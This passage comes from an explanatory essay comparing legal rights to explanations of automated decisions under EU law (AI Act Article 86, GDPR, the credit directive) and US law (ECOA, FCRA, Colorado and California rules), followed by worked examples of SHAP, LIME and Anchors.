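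Finally, the decision must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way, as under the GDPR, and she must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view of the harm is enough, which is sensible because she may need the explanation to find out whether anyone violated her rights.

### What the deployer has to explain

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making process and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

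Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, a screening tool scores them, and a recruiter reads the 50 with the highest scores. The tool's role was to determine which applications a person would read. The employer can state this without knowing how the model works, and it may be the most important fact for the other 350 applicants.

The main elements are harder to identify. They are elements of the decision, not of the model's output, so they can include reasons that had nothing to do with AI. If the recruiter rejected a shortlisted candidate for lacking a driving licence, the lack of a licence is a main element. But if no person read the application, the main elements can only be whatever produced the low score, so the employer has to know something about the model. Because the explanation only has to cover the main elements, the employer can leave out minor factors, but it can't replace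 the real reasons with more presentable ones.

BEUC argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also apply to Article 86 of the AI Act, since the Court of Justice spoke of a right to an explanation and both the GDPR and the AI Act use the word "meaningful". This is plausible, but the GDPR requires information about the "logic involved", a phrase that does not appear in Article 86. A deployer could argue that Article 86 requires it to explain more about its procedure and less about the model than the GDPR does.

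BEUC wants the explanation to include the purpose of the system, the types of personal data and the specific data it used, any other inputs, and how these led to the outcome. Most of this fits the legal text. BEUC also wants the explanation to let people tell whether the deployer broke the AI Act, for example by using biased data or an improperly validated system, or by lacking effective human oversight. That is a lot to expect from a letter about one decision. A rejected applicant can't judge a validation report, and an authority that can judge one would have to look at many cases anyway.

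BEUC's procedural requests seem more useful. It wants a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to give its reasons within a short fixed period. People could then use the right to complain in Article 85 to take an unsatisfactory answer to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. BEUC would also like deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, though a right "to obtain" an explanation suggests that the person has to ask.

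### When another law already gives the right

Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions under EU or national law. Article 86(3) makes the article apply only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation elsewhere. BEUC accepts that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR requires an explanation.

The words "to the extent" could still allow both laws to apply in a single case. If a bank relies heavily on a credit bureau's score, the GDPR requires the bureau to explain the score. That explanation does not cover what else the bank considered or how it used the score in its decision. If the decision falls outside consumer credit, the applicant could reasonably argue that Article 86 entitles her to that information.

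### The deployer must explain a system it did not build

In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice wanted to avoid a situation in which a bank had to explain logic that only the credit bureau knew. Article 86 of the AI Act deliberately creates a similar situation by putting the duty to explain on the deployer. The Act relies on two other articles to equip the deployer to meet that duty.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Providers must also supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and comprehensible to the deployer. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists the points in the article that concern explaining output. One is the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining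 its output, which the instructions must describe only "where applicable". A provider can therefore apparently sell a high-risk system that has no function for explaining individual results, so long as deployers can still interpret them.

Instructions are also limited because the provider writes them before the deployer has made any decisions. The provider can describe in a manual how a hiring tool gives weight to relevant experience, but not that the tool missed the second page of a particular applicant's CV. To explain an individual result, the deployer needs either a system function that generates the explanation or a record detailed enough for someone to work it out later.

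The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a computer's output. They must also be able to disregard or override the output. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides. These records would also help organisations explain the system's role in a decision under Article 86. If a bank's loan officers followed 4,998 of the system's last 5,000 recommendations, it would be misleading to tell an applicant that the system merely supported the officer's decision.

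Much of the evidence may still be missing. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes decisions that involve a chain of companies, including the software firm, the cloud service and the developer of the underlying model. Businesses that connect to an AI service often log inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing steps, all of which may have shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that an employer tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. If nobody recorded the version, the employer may be unable to find out why it rejected an applicant, even with the provider's full cooperation.

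The Act deals with part of this problem. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty subject to fines. But the agreement serves the provider, and the deployer has no equivalent right beyond Article 13. A careful employer will therefore use its purchase contract to require the vendor to keep version records and help answer requests.

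Article 86 does not excuse a deployer because its supplier holds the evidence, and it gives the affected person no claim against the supplier. Article 99(4) does not list Article 86 among its finable offences, so the penalty for ignoring a request for an explanation will usually depend on national law.

### When does Article 86 take effect?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them. The reasons given in its recitals are delays in producing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. EDRi argues that the Commission should have supplied guidance and resources instead of reopening the law.

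The amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 probably gives nobody an enforceable right yet, partly because the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

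Article 111(2), as amended, is a stronger obstacle to applying Article 86 now. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the new start date of December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, who include deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Every system in use in December 2026 meets that condition, so Article 86 should not yet bind its deployers.

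The same provision will limit the right after 2027. According to a recital, the exemption covers a whole type and model once a single unit has lawfully gone on sale. If a vendor sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can go on selling an unchanged version for years, and people its customers reject will have no right under Article 86. EDRi warns that this encourages providers to bring systems to market before the deadline. Because companies update AI software often, the exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model inside a screening tool looks like a significant change to its design, while a small adjustment to a threshold may not be.

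Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Someone refused a benefit with the help of an old system will therefore eventually get the right to an explanation.

The delay also postpones deployers' duty to tell people when an Annex III system is used to make or assist decisions about them, so people may not know that they have something to ask about. Complaints face a practical obstacle as well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that only a few member states, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for the Act.

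Official guidance may not settle what an explanation should contain. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026. The amended Act also requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on instructions and human oversight, but the provision does not name Article 86. BEUC had asked for guidelines on that article.

### Credit: a lower threshold

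For consumer loans, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) gives applicants a right that applies when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. Górski points out that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's. The applicant doesn't have to show that the bank drew strongly on a score, which the German claimants against SCHUFA have spent years trying to establish.

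The lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The applicant can also give the lender her point of view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. Because these rules are in a directive, she relies on the national law that implements it, and the details can vary between countries.

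The directive does not define "logic", and Górski lists what a lender might offer under that name, from a bare statement that it used an AI system to a set of formulas. The directive's wording closely resembles the GDPR's, so courts will probably interpret it in line with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which would rule out both extremes.

The explanation can also show that the lender used the wrong kind of data. Article 18(3) of the directive limits the assessment to relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If the explanation shows that the lender scored an applicant on her friends' social media accounts, she has a legal objection even if every recorded fact is correct.

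Górski concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive already provides the right to an explanation and Article 86(3) excludes cases where other EU law does so. This seems correct for ordinary consumer loans. The two provisions require almost the same explanation, since "significance and effects on the decision" is close to "the role of the AI system". But the directive does not cover mortgages or loans to businesses, while Annex III covers creditworthiness assessments of any natural person. A self-employed plumber who is refused a bank loan for a van could therefore still need Article 86.

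Losing Article 86 does ordinary borrowers little harm, because the directive's right applies now and the AI Act's exemption for older systems does not affect it.

### A refused loan and a rejected job application

Suppose a woman in Germany applies to a bank for a €10,000 consumer loan in December 2026. The bank's software combines her SCHUFA score with her income and account data and recommends refusal. A loan officer agrees. Under the German rules that implement Article 18(8), she can ask the bank for an explanation even if the officer considered her case carefully. The bank can tell her how much the SCHUFA score counted and which of her other data lowered the result.

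The bank may not know why the SCHUFA score was low. She can ask SCHUFA under the GDPR, and the German presumption should help her because the refusal closely followed the score. She may need answers from both the bank and SCHUFA to find a mistake.

In the same week, a man applies to a private company for a warehouse manager job. The company uses the screening tool from the earlier example, which ranks him 212th out of 400 applicants. If the recruiter opened only the top 50 applications, no person considered his. He can then argue that the rejection was solely automated and ask the company for an explanation under the GDPR.

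If the recruiter instead read every CV alongside its score and made a genuine judgment, the GDPR probably gives the applicant no right to an explanation. He can ask for a copy of his personal data, which should include the score, but the company doesn't have to explain it. The credit directive has no equivalent for ordinary job applications, and Article 86 of the AI Act does not yet help him.

If the same thing happens in 2028 with a newly released tool, Article 86 will apply. The company could adequately answer that the tool scored him 61 out of 100, mainly because it found no experience of managing shifts, and that the recruiter saw the score, read his CV and reached the same conclusion. If the second page of his CV describes four years of managing shifts, he will know to point that out. If the company still uses the 2026 version of the tool unchanged, Article 86 won't require it to send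 him that answer.

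## When are stated reasons specific enough in United States law?

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit decades before the GDPR. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), as amended in 1976, requires them to give a short list of the main reasons, but not to describe the logic of the decision. Regulators have worked out in some detail what may go on that list. Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is based on a similar idea.

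### The adverse action notice

The duty to give reasons arises when a lender takes "adverse action", for example by refusing a loan, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. Once the lender has a complete application, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty is the same whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision, so American applicants don't have to argue about whether it was automated, as German claimants have with SCHUFA.

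Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to be specific and to be the principal ones. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, quotes two statements that the regulation rules out. A lender can't just refer to its internal standards or policies, or just tell applicants that they failed to achieve a qualifying score. The second statement is true of everyone a scoring system rejects, so it tells applicants only that they were rejected.

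The CFPB's official commentary on section 1002.9 of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, as the words "actually applied" do in EU law. The lender can't leave out a principal factor. For example, if the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must include "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

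The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that the period was too short, but they could not tell from a factor such as "number of accounts" whether they had too many or too few.

The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgment. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score had used the same facts. If the score fell into a grey band between approval and refusal and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, a deployer must work out for itself what the "main elements" of such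 a decision are.

### How a lender picks the reasons

A model may use dozens of input variables, so the lender needs a way to choose four or fewer to report. The CFPB accepts two methods, as well as any other that gives substantially similar results. In both methods, the lender subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from a reference group's average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The reference group is either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

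In this invented example, a lender awards points for four factors and requires a total of at least 200 for a car loan. The reference group is applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Her points | Group average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Age of automobile | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Income | 90 | 82 | −8 |
| Total | 162 | 202 | 40 |

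The lender would list payment history first and length of residence second. It might add the age of the car, but it could not list income, because she did better than the group on that factor. If the lender compared her with all applicants instead, a different factor could come first.

This procedure gives her true reasons but little idea of what to do about them. If she raised her payment history to the group's average, she would gain 25 points and reach 187, but she would still be refused. The notice doesn't have to include that information, and it contains neither the points nor the pass mark.

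The method also requires each factor to have its own points. Factors do in a scorecard like this one, but not in a neural network or the fraud system with 250 decision trees, where the effect of one factor depends on the others. A lender with such a model must first calculate how much each factor contributed, and it can do so in more than one way. The commentary's test of "substantially similar" results is then hard to apply, because the lender has no points for each factor with which to carry out the two approved methods and compare their results.

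### The CFPB's circulars on complex models

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that the law does not allow lenders to use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand their own method is no defence. In a footnote, the agency added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position on complexity almost three years later.

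A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with vague reasons. The CFPB publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, but the agency explained that ticking the closest one is not enough if it is not the real reason. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should name the type of shop or goods. In a similar case in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit lines because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

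Notices need this level of detail because of their purpose, which a federal appeals court described in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983) as both protecting consumers and educating them. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions have less freedom to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason can improve their position or correct a mistake. A stated reason such as "purchasing history" does little for either purpose.

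The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it was reducing its enforcement and wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents in total and notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency did not dispute their content or conclusions.

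The legal duties are still in place, because the circulars were statements of policy that created no obligations. The rules about specific reasons and factors actually scored are in Regulation B and its commentary, which the agency did not withdraw. The withdrawal removed an explicit official statement that an opaque model is no excuse, but a court could easily reach the same conclusion, since the Act makes no exception for complex models. In practice, it matters more that the CFPB is less likely to pursue offenders. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still do so, and applicants can sue, as the plaintiff in *Fischl* did.

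Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments remove liability for disparate impact, narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three alters the rules on notices. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two civil rights and community development organisations challenged all three in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October.

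The end of disparate-impact liability makes notices less useful against discrimination. A policy has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate business justification, even if no one intended the harm. Suppose notices show that a lender marks down applicants in certain professions, and most people in those professions are women. Before July, applicants could have used that pattern to support a claim under Regulation B without proving intent. Unless the lawsuit succeeds, the same pattern will now give them a weaker claim.

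### "Key factors" behind a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a notice from anyone who takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with the "key factors" that lowered it, which explain the score rather than the decision. The Act, as quoted in the 2023 circular, defines key factors as the relevant elements that adversely affected that individual's score, listed in order of importance. The limit is four factors, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries about the person's credit.

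These key factors explain the credit score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision, and the two can differ completely. A credit bureau may have lowered an applicant's score because of high card balances, while the bank refused her because she had been in her job for only two months. The CFPB's commentary therefore does not let a lender give the key factors in place of its own reasons. Nor can a lender satisfy the ECOA just by disclosing that it consulted a credit report. If a lender refuses an applicant because the report shows overdue debts, it must give overdue debts as a reason.

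The German borrower in the previous section might have to ask both the bank and SCHUFA to find out what happened. In the United States, the lender's notices give both answers, and the sample forms combine them in one letter. The FCRA also applies when the report contributed only "in part" to the decision, so an American borrower does not have to show that the lender relied decisively on the score.

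### When a public body uses a secret score

Neither Act covers a teacher fired by a school district over poor evaluation scores, or a defendant sentenced with the help of a risk score. Both must rely on the Constitution, which forbids the state from depriving a person of liberty or property without due process of law. Courts reached different results in two well-known cases on secret algorithms.

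In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the district's use of EVAAS scores in dismissal decisions. EVAAS estimated how much each teacher had contributed to students' test results. The software company SAS kept the equations and source code secret, even from the district, so teachers could not check whether their scores were correct. The district also admitted that it would not correct a single teacher's score, because it would have to rerun the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

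The federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them a fair procedure, and rejected their other constitutional claims. It accepted that SAS might be entitled to its trade secrets, but reasoned that if a public body bases such important decisions on an algorithm that nobody affected can check, the remedy is to stop the policy while keeping the trade secrets protected. The parties settled later that year, before a final judgment, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

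In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that using a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, at sentencing did not violate due process, even though the tool's maker would not disclose how it weighted the factors. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge saw a report that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The court reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the facts about him that went into the tool, which came from public records and his own answers. The judge had also given independent reasons for the sentence. However, the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports must warn judges about the tool's weaknesses, including the secrecy of its method.

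The cases differ mainly in how much each decision depended on the score. Loomis's judge had other grounds for the sentence, whereas the Houston teachers had evidence that a score alone could end a career. The courts also disagreed about what a person needs to challenge a score. The Wisconsin court thought it was enough to check the inputs, but the Houston court wanted teachers to be able to check the calculation, much like the Vienna court in CK's case.

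The Houston view seems stronger on this point. The formula or the code can contain an error even when the inputs are correct, and Loomis could not find out which of his answers had raised his score most. When an American bank refuses someone a credit card, that person has a legal right to more specific reasons than Loomis received.

### Explanations that a doctor can check

Unlike borrowers and defendants, doctors who use decision-support software have the training to judge its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 relies on that training when it exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, no matter how well its recommendations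 are explained.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, last revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they developed it on and how they validated it. The software should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient and flag any that are missing. Suppose a program recommends a lower drug dose because of poor kidney function. A doctor can check the recommendation in a minute if the program displays the laboratory value and the published dosing rule, but she has nothing to check if it displays only "reduce dose, 87% confidence".

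A doctor needs more than a list of factors. Naming "kidney function" might be specific enough for Regulation B, but she also needs the patient's value and the rule that connects it to the dose. In an emergency, she may not have time to use even a good explanation, and the FDA takes that into account.

Software that fails the test counts as a medical device, and the developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. A neural network that nobody can interpret can still reach hospitals if evidence shows that it performs well. Under Regulation B, by contrast, a lender must state why it refused each applicant, however accurate its model is.

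### Colorado extends the list beyond credit

Colorado's broad 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination never took effect. The AI company xAI sued to block it, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court suspended its enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general, according to the National Law Review. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the lawsuit might delay the new law too, but the replacement drops the duties xAI mainly objected to. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date.

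The law covers decisions about jobs, housing, education, healthcare, insurance, lending and essential public services. It applies if a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If the decision goes against the affected person, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it.

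Colorado's Department of Law has adopted detailed rules. It published the first version, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August and revised it in October. The first version borrows heavily from Regulation B. The deployer must give the principal reasons specifically, and a reference to internal policies is not enough. The draft also goes further than federal law. If a reason rests on a score, the deployer must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. For instance, a landlord would have to tell a tenant that he must pay a double deposit because he scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on his rental history and credit score. If the reason is an inference, such as a guess about someone's socioeconomic status, the deployer must identify both the inference and the data that led to it.

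The proposed rule also restates the CFPB's position on opaque models, that a deployer does not comply with the law if it cannot accurately explain why the system influenced the decision as it did.

Some of the draft's examples are surprisingly lenient. It accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason, although the affected person cannot tell from this which condition the deployer means or whether the record is right. That is too vague by the standard of the CFPB's shopping example. She could still follow up, because the draft entitles her to the name of every source of her data on request, including data brokers.

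Lenders that already send ECOA or FCRA notices could reuse the reasons in them and would only have to add information about the system and about the applicant's rights to correct her data and have a person review the decision. Colorado's requirement to give reasons therefore matters most where federal law requires none, for example when a bank sends an existing debt to collections. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly cover that case and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

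Zweifel-Keegan notes that the right to correct data does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores, so the tenant could correct a false entry in his rental history but not his score of 82. Enforcement may be lenient at first. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted a binding grace period instead, because such a statement does not restrict later enforcement.

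### California asks how the system was used

California's rules on automated decision-making technology start on the same day but resemble the GDPR more than Regulation B. They are part of the state's privacy law and apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. They cover systems that make significant decisions without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

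The business must tell people before it uses such a system on them, and let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Exceptions include one for hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job and do not discriminate unlawfully. People can also ask for an account of their own case, which describes the process instead of giving reasons as Colorado's law requires. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the account covers the system's purpose, how it processed the person's information to produce the output, the output itself and how the business used it.

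Both states' rules could apply to the warehouse manager from the previous section if nobody opened his application. If the recruiter read his CV and judged it for herself, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's still would if the score affected her choice, and from January they would entitle him to the principal reasons. A European applicant in the same position must wait until Article 86 applies.

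### What a list leaves out

A rule that requires lenders to list their reasons is easy to apply. Lenders know what to send and by when, and a court can decide whether "purchasing history" is too vague without first interpreting "meaningful information about the logic involved". Trade secrets cause less trouble, because naming a factor reveals little to a competitor. An American applicant should also have her reasons within about a month, while they are still useful, whereas CK was still waiting more than five years after winning in court.

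In return, the applicant learns less than she would under the EU standard. The woman in the car loan example would read "payment history" and "length of residence", while the EU standard would also entitle her to learn how the lender used her data. If the lender had counted someone else's missed payment against her, she would learn from the American notice only that her payment history was a problem. She could get a free copy of her credit report under the FCRA and find the wrong entry there, but not if the mistake was in the lender's own records.

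A list of reasons leaves out the most when factors interact. Suppose a model penalises a short period of residence only in people who have recently opened an account. The lender could truthfully list "length of residence" and "recently opened account", and an applicant would assume that each had counted against her separately. She would not learn that neither would have hurt her application alone. Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her this, because lenders need not explain how a factor affected the decision. The EU standard arguably does require it, because the combination is part of the procedure the lender actually applied.

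## Which technical methods produce explanations, and what do they deliver?

When two facts lower an applicant's score only in combination, a lender can't simply look up each one's effect. Four well-known methods approach this problem differently: Shapley attributions (usually computed with a tool called SHAP), local surrogate models such as LIME, Anchors, and counterfactual search. They work on almost any model because they feed it made-up applicants and record the scores.

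A small invented rule shows what each method delivers. A lender computes

score = 50 + income in thousands − 10 per missed payment − 15 if there is both a missed payment and a recent move

and approves loans at 70 or above. An applicant earns €35,000, has missed one payment and has recently moved. She scores 50 + 35 − 10 − 15 = 60, so the lender refuses her. Nobody needs a post-hoc explanation of such a simple rule, but its simplicity makes it possible to check each method's answer.

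### Shapley attributions

An attribution needs something to compare the applicant with. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, compares a refused applicant with someone the lender would approve and divides the difference in their scores among the input variables. Suppose the reference applicant earns €40,000, has missed no payments and has not moved. He scores 90, which is 30 points more than the refused applicant, so the method divides those 30 points among the variables.

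Now turn the reference applicant into the refused one by changing one fact at a time. Lowering the income from 40 to 35 always costs 5 points. The missed payment costs 10 points if it comes before the move and 25 if it comes after. The move costs nothing if it comes first and 15 points if it follows the missed payment. Three facts can come in six orders, and the missed payment precedes the move in half of them. The averages are

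- income: −5
- missed payment: (−10 − 25) / 2 = −17.5
- recent move: (0 − 15) / 2 = −7.5

and they add up to −30. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this way of sharing in 1953, to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For K input variables, the share of variable k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other variables. Here v(S) is the score of a hybrid who has the refused applicant's values for the variables in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before k.

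If each variable has its own points, as in an ordinary scorecard, the order doesn't matter and the formula reduces to subtracting one person's points from the other's. This is essentially the method the CFPB accepts for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. Shapley attributions extend this method to models in which the variables have no points of their own.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which explains a prediction by adding each variable's contribution to the model's average prediction, rather than to the prediction for one reference applicant. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions of this kind with three properties. The average prediction and the contributions sum to the model's actual output, an absent variable gets zero, and a variable's attribution does not fall if the model changes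 so that the variable contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other variables are present.

The proof applies only after someone has defined "absent", so it doesn't determine whom to compare the applicant with. In the loan example, the lender might compare her with an approved applicant who earns €40,000 and has one missed payment but no recent move. He scores 80, and the 20-point gap consists of −5 for income, 0 for the missed payment and −15 for the move. The lender might instead compare her with someone who also has a missed payment and a recent move but earns €60,000. That person scores 85, and income accounts for the whole gap. Depending on the comparison, the lender could truthfully give any of the three facts as the main reason.

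Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit data. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as card limits. The late payments were the main reason for refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. With the same record and model, credit use became the main reason when the comparison was with people who had narrowly passed, had more similar payment histories, and used 27% of their credit on average. Regulation B doesn't settle which narrowly passing applicants a lender should use for the comparison.

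A lender must also decide which variables to change together. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and the percentage of credit used as a single block, because the third follows from the other two and changing one alone would produce a combination no applicant could have. The lender then knows that the block lowered the score, but not whether to write "balance too high" or "limit too low" in the notice.

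Each added variable doubles the number of hybrids to compute. Three variables require 2³ = 8 hybrids, while the 87 variables in the payment-fraud system described earlier would require about 1.5 × 10²⁶. Software therefore uses sampling, or shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

The applicant can't work out what would have got her the loan, even from exact Shapley values. She was 10 points short and would have scored 75, enough for approval, if she hadn't moved. But the attribution for her move is only −7.5, so she might conclude that she would have been refused anyway. A second lender could use a rule without any interaction: 50 + income − 17.5 per missed payment − 7.5 for a recent move. Both applicants would get the same scores and Shapley values as before, but without the move she would have scored 67.5 and still been refused.

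### LIME: a simpler model for one neighbourhood

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed replacing a complicated model f with a simple model g that imitates it only for cases similar to the applicant's. From a family of simple models, LIME chooses the one that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how much g's answers differ from f's, with the weights π making nearby cases count more. Ω measures how complicated g is, for example by the number of variables it uses. In practice the software works in four steps:

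1. It generates variations of the applicant's file.
2. It runs the real model on each variation.
3. It gives each variation a weight of e^(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original file and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. It fits a weighted linear model that uses only a few variables.

In a simplified version for the loan example, the software varies income and switches the missed payment and the move on and off. Suppose a file with one switch changed counts a quarter as much as a file with neither changed, and a file with both changed counts a sixteenth as much. The best linear imitation is then

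59.6 + income − 22 for a missed payment − 12 for a recent move.

The imitation gives the applicant a score of 60.6 instead of her real 60. Without the move, it would give her 72.6 instead of 75, so it gets both decisions right. With neither the missed payment nor the move, it would give her 94.6 instead of 85. It is less accurate there because that version of her file had little weight in the fit.

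The numbers depend on the size of the neighbourhood. If all variations count equally, the penalties are 17.5 and 7.5, the same as the first set of Shapley values. As the neighbourhood shrinks, they approach 25 and 15, the amounts she would have gained by removing each fact alone. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb. Their version, Kernel SHAP, uses weights that make the fitted model reproduce the Shapley values.

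Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may be unable to produce a faithful explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggest estimating how well LIME's linear approximation fits the model and showing the user the result. Nair and colleagues doubt that LIME suits credit refusals at all, because the approved applicant used for comparison may be too different from the refused one for the linear approximation to fit.

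LIME has a stronger record as a tool for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. That association was an accident of the data, and the accuracy figure didn't reveal that the program depended on it. A developer can find such a fault even if LIME's imitation of the program is imperfect, but an explanation of why someone was refused a loan is reliable only if the imitation is accurate in her case.

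### Anchors: a rule that is enough for the result

Two years after introducing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) addressed one of its weaknesses in *Anchors*. A person who sees a LIME explanation can't tell which other cases it applies to. An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions define the cases it covers. If a case meets those conditions, the model will almost always give the same answer, whatever the other facts are.

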